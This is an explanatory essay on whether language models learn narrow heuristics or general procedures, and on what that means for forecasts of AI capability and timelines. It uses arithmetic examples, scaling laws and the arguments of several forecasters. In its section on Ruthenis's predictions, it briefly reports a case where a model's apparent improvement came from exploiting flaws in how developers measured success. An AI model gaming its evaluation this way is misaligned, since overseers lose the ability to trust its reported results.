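# How the question of whether AI models learn heuristics or algorithms shapes forecasts of their capabilities

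## What heuristics and algorithms are, and why forecasters care

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Through this training, and later training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, models learn to add numbers, translate and write software without programmers coding those abilities by hand. Researchers and AI forecasters disagree about what form these abilities take inside the network. On the heuristics view, larger models and more data mostly add simple rules and stored patterns, so models remain competent mainly on problems similar to their training data. On the general-procedures view, the same growth, together with later training, produces procedures that also work on unfamiliar problems. Timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, depend partly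 on which view the forecaster holds.

A heuristic, in this debate, is a simple rule that gives right answers on a limited range of inputs and isn't guaranteed to work outside it. An algorithm, or general procedure, is a sequence of steps that solves every instance of a problem, including sizes and surface forms that never appeared in training. Logicians set a similar standard for an effective method, which they define as a finite list of exact instructions that always finishes, always gives the correct answer and requires no ingenuity. Memorisation means storing particular answers rather than rules that produce them. People often call both memorisation and heuristics "pattern matching", but only a rule can give the right answer to a question that never occurred in the training data.

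### One sum, worked three ways

Arithmetic is a convenient example of the difference because the algorithm is familiar. For this reason, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to ask whether language models add as children do on paper, recall sums from their training data, or do something in between. They found sets of narrow rules inside the models they studied. A model can get 226 + 68, a sum adapted from a subtraction in their paper, right in any of the three ways.

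Adding by memorisation requires a table of sums. For whole numbers from 0 to 999, the table has a million entries, one for each ordered pair, and the entry for 226 and 68 is 294. If that pair is missing, the table can't be used to find its sum.

Two heuristics can together find a sum even though neither can add. The first applies when one number is between 220 and 230 and the other is between 65 and 70, and it places the answer between 285 and 300. The second applies when one number ends in 6 and the other in 8, and it makes the answer end in 4. The only number that fits both rules is 294. In a network, each rule would raise the scores of the candidate answers that fit it, so the answer that fits both would score highest.

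Column addition reaches the same answer by a different method. In the ones column, 6 and 8 make 14, so you write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 make 9. The 2 in the hundreds column stays the same, so the answer is 294.

A correct answer alone does not show whether a system used heuristics or an algorithm. Suppose an examiner sets a thousand sums with numbers below 1,000, and one system has a large stock of rules while another does column addition. Both may score 100 percent. The examiner then asks for the sum of two forty-digit numbers. There are roughly 10^80 such pairs, too many to store in a table. Rules fitted to numbers below 1,000 do not apply, and even a last-digit rule extended to longer numbers would give only one digit of the answer. Column addition, unlike the heuristics, is guaranteed to work here, because a column can total at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so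 the carry never exceeds 1 and the same step works in every column.

The rules can also leave the answer undecided on problems they cover. Both numbers in 221 + 66 fall inside the range rule, and a last-digit rule for 1 and 6 makes the answer end in 7. But 287 and 297 both end in 7 and lie between 285 and 300, so both fit. A third rule could exclude 297, for instance by putting the answer below 295 whenever the first number is under 225 and the second is under 70. On the heuristics view, a network improves by adding rules like this, which fill gaps and raise its score without changing the kind of thing it has learned.

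Forty-digit numbers are one example of an out-of-distribution input, which differs from the training data in a way that rules fitted to that data may not handle. An examiner can also keep the numbers short and change an assumption. This produces a counterfactual task, in which the procedure still applies but the remembered answers do not. In base 9, for example, each column carries at nine instead of ten. Adding 6 and 8 gives one nine with 5 left over, so the last digit is 5 and 1 is carried. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make exactly one nine, so the next digit is 0 and 1 is carried again, which gives 305. A person who understands carrying has to change only one step. The base-10 rules still produce 294, which is not a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

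The distinction is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. Over a finite range of inputs, a large enough collection of rules can be as accurate as an algorithm. A system can also have an algorithm but execute it unreliably. If it gets each column of a forty-column sum right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole sum right only about two times in three. A wrong answer to a long sum is therefore weak evidence that the system lacks the procedure. The pattern of errors is more informative, because execution errors become steadily more likely as the numbers get longer, whereas a collection of rules should fail quickly once the inputs leave the range it covers.

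### What "the model" refers to

Claims that "the model" can or cannot add also depend on how much machinery the speaker has in mind.

In the narrowest sense, "the model" means one pass through the network. The network takes in text, runs its layers once in a fixed order, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each pass does a fixed amount of computation, so a long procedure in which each step depends on the last may not fit. Studies of model internals mostly examine the model in this sense. They look for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers have shown to carry out a particular computation.

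A model can also write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that comes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as scratch paper, and no single pass has to carry out a whole algorithm. To add forty-digit numbers column by column, for example, a pass needs only to combine two digits and a carry, which a small table of memorised sums can handle. The network may hold nothing more than stored facts and a tendency to take the columns in order, yet the network and its scratch paper together carry out a general procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Developers have since trained "reasoning systems" that routinely write such chains.

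These two senses overlap slightly, because any answer longer than one token already takes several passes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares written reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens with short answers, which are capped at 32 tokens on some tests. It therefore treats the short answers as an approximation to a single pass.

Finally, "the model" may mean a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory, or a program that runs code. The software that connects these tools to the network is called scaffolding, and a model that uses it to pursue a goal over many steps is an agent. Such a system can add forty-digit numbers by writing one line of Python. Python then supplies the addition algorithm, while the network identifies the problem as one for Python and writes the correct line of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction between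 a model such as GPT-5 and a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

A finding about a network's single pass may not hold for the same network writing at length, or for the full system with tools. A network that uses heuristics within a single pass may still carry out an algorithm when it writes out the steps, and a system that adds perfectly with Python may contain a network that never learned to carry. For most forecasts the full system matters most, since that is what a company deploys. But tools help most where somebody has already built the procedure. For a problem that nobody has solved, there may be no such tool, and the system must then put the procedure together itself.

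### What scaling laws predict

Much of the confidence in AI forecasts comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. The error in question is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

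L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit E, A, B, a and b to the results of training runs. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. If a were 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the number of parameters would halve the second term. Developers fit the curve to results from small models and extend it to large ones. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), OpenAI used this method to forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1 percent of the resources used for GPT-4.

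The formula predicts an average over a great deal of text, but it does not predict which abilities will come with a given loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Attempts to extend the laws from loss to particular tasks have had mixed success. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of the cases they reviewed. Loss is still useful for comparing models, because earlier work reported by Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even ones nobody could have named beforehand. But a falling loss curve gives little warning of what a lower loss will bring, and it does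 not show whether the error fell because the model learned another thousand range rules or because it learned to carry.

### Why timelines depend on the answer

In June 2024, a writer who posts as eggsyntax explained the connection to forecasting in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay for readers concerned with AI safety. The essay was prompted by a sharp disagreement about scaling. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in *Situational Awareness*, published that month, that further scaling could plausibly produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles to test reasoning on new problems, held that language models match patterns from a vast store of examples, and that no amount of scaling would let them do such work.

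eggsyntax defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought together with the ability to apply it in novel situations. This asks for more than an algorithm for addition. A model might hold a thousand separate algorithms and still be unable to assemble a new one for a problem that fits none of them. The general-procedures view, in the form that matters to forecasters, has to include some of that second ability.

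Eggsyntax concluded that the field is "at least one significant breakthrough away" from dangerous artificial general intelligence if language models are fundamentally incapable of some kinds of reasoning, another hundredfold or so of scaling will not fix this, and scaffolding and tools cannot adequately work around it. In that case, short timelines become less plausible, because nobody can use a trend line to predict when a breakthrough will happen. If there is no such barrier, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes much more credible.

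All three conditions have to hold, but it is easy to argue only for the first. A limit on what one pass through the network can do has no bearing on the third. Whether the second holds depends on the kind of failure. According to the essay, the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken have suggested that the problem may be unreliability. A system that fails at 5 percent of steps will get through fifteen steps in a row less than half the time. If unreliability is the problem, scaling should help, because it only needs to make each step more reliable.

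eggsyntax did not claim to know the answer, and in June 2024 put the chance that the existing architecture, with scaffolding and tools, would come to do original AI research at 65 percent, "with high uncertainty" (later estimates were more confident). One commenter objected to the direction of the inference. If language models lack some essential ingredient, the commenter wrote, then a smaller system that has it might compete with them, and powerful AI could arrive sooner than the trend lines suggest. On this reading a missing ingredient mostly widens the range of plausible dates.

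The answer affects three more specific expectations, most immediately how well a model will handle unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that does very well on published accounting exams might be given the accounts of a company whose conventions are found nowhere else. If the model relies on heuristics, its exam score is a poor guide, and its performance should drop wherever the company's conventions depart from the textbook. If it has learned general procedures, it should need little more than an explanation of the conventions.

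Whether models learn heuristics or algorithms matters especially for original research, because many forecasts of rapid progress depend on AI being able to do it. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of later work on the question, eggsyntax notes that fast-timeline scenarios have language models speeding up AI research itself, which depends on reasoning well in novel domains. A model restricted to patterns near its training data should be useful as an assistant but poor at making discoveries. It might still make some, because some open problems lie close to known techniques, and on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer or a person can check quickly and reliably, a system can make many guesses and keep the one that passes. A discovery made this way may depend a good deal on the checker.

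Heuristics and algorithms also differ in whether they lead forecasters to expect abrupt gains. If a model learns rules that each cover a small part of a task, its scores should rise gradually as it learns more of them. If it learns a general procedure, such as carrying in addition, it becomes able to do sums of every length at about the same time. Researchers call an ability emergent when scores stay near chance in smaller models and rise sharply in larger ones. In a related change called grokking, a single network first fits its training examples and only much later in training, often suddenly, begins to solve unseen ones. A forecaster who thinks that models acquire general procedures therefore has some reason to expect abrupt gains that a smooth loss curve would not reveal. This reason is not conclusive, since a procedure can also become reliable gradually, and scores would then rise as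 gradually as they would if the model were accumulating separate rules.

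## The case that models mostly accumulate heuristics

Language models have passed many tests that people once thought would require general reasoning, so anyone who holds the heuristics view has to explain how a stock of narrow rules could pass them. The explanation starts with the training data, which contains so much text that an examiner who writes a seemingly new question can't easily tell whether it already included a solution to that question, or to one much like it. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that people overestimate how far models generalise because they have a poor idea of which solutions the data contain. If so, success on a question rarely proves that a model has a general procedure.

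If a critic can credit any success to unseen training data, no success can count against the view that models mostly accumulate heuristics. Its holders therefore also cite failures, which can reveal narrowness even when the training data is unknown. A model may do one task extremely well and fail at another that is almost the same. Ruthenis thinks this differs from ordinary human weakness. People are bad at whole subjects, but someone who can do one task can usually do a nearly identical one, which is often not true of models. A general procedure should cover both tasks, so failing at one suggests that the model lacks such a procedure. Occasional slips are weaker evidence, because a model can have a procedure and execute it unreliably.

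Another argument for the heuristics view is that models have improved unevenly, with large gains in mathematics and programming, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to success. If this training taught reasoning in general, a model that had become much better at competition mathematics should also have become much better at judging a business plan. However, developers concentrate on subjects that are easy to grade, so we would expect uneven gains whether models learn heuristics or algorithms. A better test is whether training on one subject improves performance on subjects that developers left out.

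If all three premises hold, scaling up a model widens its coverage without making it more general. Ruthenis describes newer models as having bigger sets of templates, which make them useful for slightly more tasks and let them fool people for longer.

### Points and their neighbourhoods

Ruthenis illustrates the view with a picture adapted from Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the mathematical theory of intelligence. In this picture, every possible problem has a location in a space, with similar problems close together. Ruthenis thinks the problems a model can solve form small, separate clusters, rather than one connected region with a fairly simple shape that testers could gradually map. Each cluster would consist of a problem whose solution appears in the training data and the slight variations on it that the model can also handle.

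A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why accumulating heuristics suggests diminishing returns. Suppose problems differ in twelve respects, each with ten settings, which makes 10^12 possible problems. Suppose also that each solved problem in the training data covers itself and its immediate neighbours, which are one setting away in a single respect. Each problem has at most 24 neighbours, so a billion solved problems cover at most 25 billion, or 2.5 percent of the space. Ten times as much data could raise this to 25 percent. But if the problems are slightly more complicated and differ in fifteen respects, the original billion cover only about 0.003 percent, while a general procedure would cover every problem in both cases.

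The result depends on neighbourhoods staying the same size as models grow. If larger models also generalise further from each example, coverage could rise much faster than the amount of data. The calculation also gives every problem equal weight, but most requests resemble ones that others have made. A model could therefore handle most of its users' work while covering a tiny part of the space.

This matters most on long tasks. An agent that works for days accumulates decisions, constraints and half-finished parts that exist nowhere else, so its task becomes less and less like anything in the training data. For Ruthenis, genuine agency means staying on target even then. In March 2025 he thought models were still as bad at this as they had been in the time of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Software agents failed once the code became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops.

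In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis connected this to algorithms. He would have expected models trained to reason at length to learn a compact reasoning procedure that would let them continue productively for as long as a problem required. Instead, each model seemed to have a fixed horizon, which developers could extend only with further training. He expected agents to follow the same pattern, with the cost of training rising steeply. Whether a longer horizon refutes him therefore also depends on how much extra training produced it and whether the gain appears on tasks unlike those in the training.

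### What Ruthenis predicted

*A Bear Case* turns the argument into predictions, some with dates.

| Subject | Prediction in March 2025 | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Scaling GPT-4 up by 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 times brings subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | Through 2029 |
| Reinforcement learning | Models become reliable tools in fixed environments but fail outside them, and gains don't carry over to subjects where checking is hard | None |
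| Mathematics | A model probably beats FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, but longer reasoning probably doesn't solve mathematics as a whole | End of 2025 for FrontierMath |
| Agents | Language models become widely used tools, but the current approach produces neither broad agents nor autonomous engineers with ten times the usual output | By the 2030s |
| Autonomous innovation | Reports of AI models innovating on their own turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | None |
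| A different approach | Someone finds a new approach that leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Probably the 2030s; roughly 5 to 15 years |

Ruthenis based his prediction about innovation on three reports he had examined. In one, most of the improvement came from the model exploiting flaws in how its developers measured success. In another, scientists chose a problem they already knew was ripe for a solution, then picked the correct hypothesis from several that the model offered. Ruthenis thought that choosing the problem was most of the work. Similarly, he argued that users supply much of the intelligence in brainstorming by noticing which of a model's suggestions are worth following.

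Ruthenis presented all this as a baseline that further advances might overturn, although he expected rival accounts to lose their credibility by the end of 2025. He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. He didn't define "solved", so it isn't clear how much mathematics AI would have to do before this exception applied.

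### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth (2025) argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that models could hardly deliberate across many tokens, because training rewards them for predicting the next token and each pass does a fixed amount of computation. He used this to explain the limits he saw in them, but has since moved away from the view.

A commenter pointed out a mistake in this. When a network processes a token, it can use internal results it computed at earlier tokens, so training rewards it for computing things early that will help with much later text. Wyeth agreed that this undermined an important part of his model. Another commenter then showed that the correction had a limit. Information has to move up a layer whenever it passes to a later token, so no chain of computation inside the network can be longer than its number of layers, however long the text is. The model can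 only extend the chain by writing out intermediate results.

Wyeth accepted this too, but he still didn't expect long written reasoning to work well, because he thought it would require goal-directed thinking that nobody knew how to train. By late 2025 he had concluded that he was wrong, and wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale. In 2026, after a strong result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he conceded a bet to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with shorter timelines, about the length of tasks that AI could complete. He now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, but still gave much later dates a substantial probability.

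This is meaningful evidence against the forecasts Wyeth had drawn from the view, though he said the bet wasn't his main reason for changing his mind. It is weaker evidence about what models contain, because a very large stock of heuristics might also be enough to complete long software tasks. Wyeth had named a more demanding test in February 2025, when he said that a correct and reasonably novel paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, with a language model as its main contributor, would "completely change my mind".

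### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet's version of the view starts from his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. He distinguished this from skill at any particular task, because a developer can produce that skill by supplying enough data.

Suppose two systems get the same score on an exam about completing tax returns, but one learned from fifty worked examples and the other from five million. When the government redesigns the form, the first system needs about fifty more examples, while the second may need millions. A forecaster could have predicted which system would cope with the change only by knowing how efficiently each one learned.

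François Chollet argues that the industry's focus on model size blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) maintained that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on huge bodies of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". He wanted benchmarks that measure how well a system works out rules and explores unfamiliar environments, and how efficiently it picks up skills.

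His ARC puzzles are an attempt at such a benchmark. He treats the ability to adapt as a matter of degree and doesn't claim that models have none. In a remark reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, he described the first ARC set as the most basic test of this ability he could design. A system that failed it had almost no ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but passing showed only that the ability was above zero. His assessment was much the same in 2026, when he launched ARC-AGI-3, the third version. Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* describes it as a test that people can master and most AI systems can't.

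Chollet's distinction is related to the one between heuristics and algorithms but isn't the same. We would expect a system that collects rules one at a time to learn slowly. But a system might also need a million sums to discover column addition, and then be able to add numbers of any length. Its developer would have to train it on those sums only once, since every copy of the model would have the skill.

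The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel looks for evidence in how AI companies spend their money. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he points to the many firms that build practice environments for language models, where a model might learn to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that most of this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. By AGI he means AI that could completely automate about 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

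Companies now pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, and then train models to imitate what they write. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares this work to expert systems, an earlier kind of AI in which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. He takes the effort this requires as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that an AGI would need.

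Patel's best example is a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel sees the need for that training as the problem. Each laboratory prepares slides differently, and the next small task would need another training run. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their jobs.

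Patel accepts that it's more efficient to teach a model common skills once, such as using a browser, than to have every copy learn them separately. But he thinks most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge. Others reply that AI companies need only build an automated AI researcher, which could then solve the problem of learning from experience. Patel argues that a company with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. He also finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century.

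The point about PowerPoint is less convincing than the rest. A company may teach models to make slides because customers will pay for it this year, while another of its teams works on automating research, so its spending is weak evidence of how well its leaders expect models to generalise. A commenter on the essay raised the more serious objection that even if AI agents needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could gather it at once and pool what they learned. As a group, they might learn a new job faster than a human would. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel.

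### Why holders of the view discount benchmarks

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, so its score is useful only if it predicts performance on tasks outside the sample. People's scores often do, because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. Someone who does well on a difficult mathematics exam will probably also learn an unfamiliar filing system quickly. But when developers train a model on problems like those in the exam, its score can rise without its other abilities improving. Coaching people for an IQ test similarly raises their scores and makes the scores less informative. Moreover, a task that requires general reasoning from a person may not require it from a machine, as with chess programs, which play superbly but can do nothing else.

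Ruthenis applied this suspicion to METR, an organisation that measures AI time horizons. Before reading about its method, he expected that some unintended feature made its tasks easier than real work. He found one that METR had described itself. Its tasks were unusually tidy and gave fewer chances for error than real projects do.

Patel proposes revenue as a more informative measure. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argues that companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. In December 2025 he estimated that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below this. He rejects slow adoption as the explanation, because a truly capable AI could read a company's files in minutes and would be easier to take on than a new employee. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and regulation, so the shortfall shows that something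 is missing, but not that the missing thing is generality.

Forecasters who dismiss benchmarks and wait for stronger evidence can lose most of their chance to notice an error early. When a reader asked what observations would change Ruthenis's mind, the discussion under *A Bear Case* turned to a list he had made. A critic objected that its items, such as completing a Pokémon game at the first attempt or making human decision-makers superfluous, would already amount to AGI. Another reader defended the list but accepted that people might therefore be unable to tell that AGI was near until the last moment. Chollet's puzzles and Wyeth's research paper are more useful for catching errors early, because an AI system could pass either test well before it could do everything.

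### What the view implies for forecasts

If performance falls as tasks move away from the training data, a new model should improve mainly in the subjects its developers trained it for. Progress across the economy would then depend on how quickly developers could build training for one kind of work after another. Patel suspects that even this will be expensive. He cites the researcher Toby Ord's estimate, pieced together from OpenAI's published charts, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to produce a gain comparable to that of a new GPT generation.

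Models should contribute least to original research when it requires finding a new concept or deciding which question to pursue. Ruthenis doubted that faster checking of conjectures would transform even mathematics, because it is hard to verify that a line of research is worth following. If that is right, forecasters shouldn't expect current models to start a cycle in which AI rapidly improves AI, at least where the cycle depends on such judgements.

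Scaling the current approach should also produce few sudden gains, but this doesn't imply slow progress overall. Ruthenis believes that few major insights remain, and that the decisive one might be only a slight change to existing models. He expects that, by default, everyone will die within a year of its discovery, a forecast that also assumes people would fail to control the resulting AI. A commenter objected that earlier architecture changes had altered the pace of improvement far less than such a rapid transformation would require.

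Patel thinks the missing ability, continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after release), will arrive gradually. He expects companies to make partial progress and competitors to copy each advance, and he thinks reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. He forecasts that by 2030 AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars but still won't have automated all knowledge work.

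None of these dates is very distant. Ruthenis's 5 to 15 years, counted from March 2025, run from 2030 to 2040. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum post, gives 2 to 10 years. Its author also doubts that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, will be enough for transformative AI, but expects them to speed up the search for a successor. That expectation fits the heuristics view if the search depends mostly on writing code and running experiments, which models can already help with, but less well if it depends on an idea unlike anything in the training data.

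## The case that models learn general procedures

People who think that models learn general procedures see the size of the training data as evidence for their view. As the data become more varied, a network needs more separate rules to fit them, while one general procedure stays the same size. On the heuristics view, the size of the data instead explains how a stock of narrow rules could pass so many tests.

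### The cost of separate rules

Addition shows how quickly the difference grows. Storing the sum of two numbers below 1,000 takes about 11 bits, so a table of 100 answers takes about 1,100 bits and a table of all one million takes about 11 million. If a program for column addition takes 10,000 bits, the table is shorter up to about 900 sums, and after that the program is shorter by a widening margin. A set of range rules and last-digit rules would be more compact than the table, but it too would have to grow to cover larger numbers.

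Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use a formal version of this reasoning called minimum description length. Each possible rule has a length in bits, and an idealised learner picks the shortest rule that fits every training example. Because there are few short rules, a wrong one is unlikely to fit a large number of examples by luck. If the true rule is K bits long and the learner sees n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − d,

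error rate on new examples ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

With K = 10,000, a million examples and d = 0.01, the learned rule is wrong on at most 0.7 percent of new examples. Making a finite set of candidate rules a million times larger barely raises this limit, because it has about the same effect as adding 20 bits to K. A network big enough to memorise its training data may therefore still find the general rule, provided that training favours short rules.

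However, the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and forecasters mostly want to know how models handle other kinds. Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with the task of recognising strings of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing them can take fewer bits than stating a rule that compares the blocks, so the learner picks the list and wrongly rejects 000111.

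They also tested whether real transformers make this kind of mistake by training small networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with every result reduced to a single digit. One network kept all the working in its context, as in an ordinary chain of thought. The other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a fresh context, without access to the rest of the working, and passed back only the answer. Both got nearly every problem right when the working was within the training limit of 595 tokens. When the working exceeded that limit by 25 to 50 percent, the recursive model still scored 99.3 percent, but the ordinary network scored 24.5 percent. Beyond twice the limit, the ordinary network did about as well as random guessing.

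In further experiments, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts, such as making a value from deep in the working equal to the final answer in every training example. Once they broke the link, the ordinary network was right less than 15 percent of the time in all six versions of the experiment, and it gave the shortcut's answer in 70 to 99 percent of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to the shortcuts, scored at least 86 percent. They also proved that a transformer given the complete working can represent the correct rule with little overhead, but a shorter rule fitted the training examples equally well.

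The simplicity argument is therefore strongest where the training data are varied enough to rule out the shortcuts. Internet text rules out far more of them than a set of artificial expressions does, but nobody can list the ones that remain.

Another difficulty is that a rule can be short in a programming language and still be hard for a network to learn. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A programmer can do this in one line of code, but the networks failed to fit even their training examples. They did learn to tell which of two symbols was more common, and this skill carried over to longer strings. Whether a skill carried over also depended on how the network encoded the positions of its inputs. It therefore matters which procedures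 are easy for a transformer to learn, and researchers have made only limited progress in working that out.

### What transformers can compute

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation in a single pass, but it can do more by writing out intermediate steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the mathematical results, a transformer with no limit on its intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules, and it can carry out any algorithm. The transformer writes down the machine's current state and the contents of its tape, then uses further text to work out each step. Because the table is finite, a fixed network can hold it, and the growing text serves as the memory.

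These proofs make it hard to argue that the architecture itself prevents general reasoning, and eggsyntax cited them in 2024 only for that purpose. However, the version just described requires the network's numerical precision to increase slowly with the length of the input. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. Beyond some length, its codes for positions start to repeat, and very small attention weights (the numbers that set how much each earlier token counts) round to zero. The paper also proves that an agent built from such transformers can simulate any Turing machine if it has an external memory and simple tools. The precision requirement matters little for most forecasts, since every physical computer also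 fails on long enough inputs and companies already deploy models with tools.

The more serious objection is that a network may be able to represent a procedure but never learn it in training. Altabaa and colleagues compared the behaviour of transformers with predictions from seven theories, most of them about what one pass can compute. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. The "easy" predictions often rely on a network that a theorist designed by hand, which training may not produce. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a result by Jiang and colleagues that partly answers this objection, because it covers only transformers that an idealised learning procedure would find, though real training differs from that procedure.

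In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a small programming language that can express any computation and trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to execute programs in it one step at a time. The training programs were random and meaningless, and none took more than 128 lines to execute. They then tested the transformer on human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. These took up to 7,552 lines to execute, and the transformer got every token right.

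This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a general procedure, but Xu and colleagues made the task much easier than learning from ordinary text. Every training example showed the correct next step, and the examples covered every type of step in the language. Separate software deleted intermediate work once it was finished, so the network never had to read more than 4,096 tokens. The test problems were small, with numbers of at most ten binary digits.

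A language model has to learn from text in which people leave out most of their reasoning steps. A commenter on eggsyntax's follow-up essay, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), pointed out that textbook writers skip steps they assume readers can fill in. The commenter guessed that OpenAI had overcome this problem with its o1 model by generating training data with explicit steps. If so, the results of Xu and colleagues apply more to reasoning models than to models that have only learned to predict ordinary text.

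### Slips on long tasks

A model may also know a procedure but fail to complete it. If it gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Its chance of success falls to 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Errors per step | Success over 15 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
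|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 1% | 86% | 37% | about 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | about 693 |

A model that gets 5 percent of steps wrong will seem unable to do hundred-step problems, although it may have the same procedure as a model that usually solves them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by removing every other source of difficulty. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models had all the facts and the complete plan, and all but the smallest got the first step almost perfectly right. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half its totals right within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

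But the errors weren't independent. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned at length before answering weren't affected. In a version of the task with many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

If slips are the problem, catching them should be enough to make a very long task possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect run on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves at that size. Even with an independent error rate of one in a million, a model would finish without a mistake only about a third of the time. The system in the paper gave each move to a separate agent, discarded suspicious responses and took votes until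 one answer was far enough ahead. Most projects, however, don't divide into tiny steps as neatly as this puzzle does.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the independence assumption to METR's data on more realistic tasks. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's success rate then has a half-life, so doubling a task's length squares it. Under this model, the task length an agent can manage 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times the length it can manage half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR's figures were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough, given how noisy the data were, and took the overall fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps that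 must all succeed.

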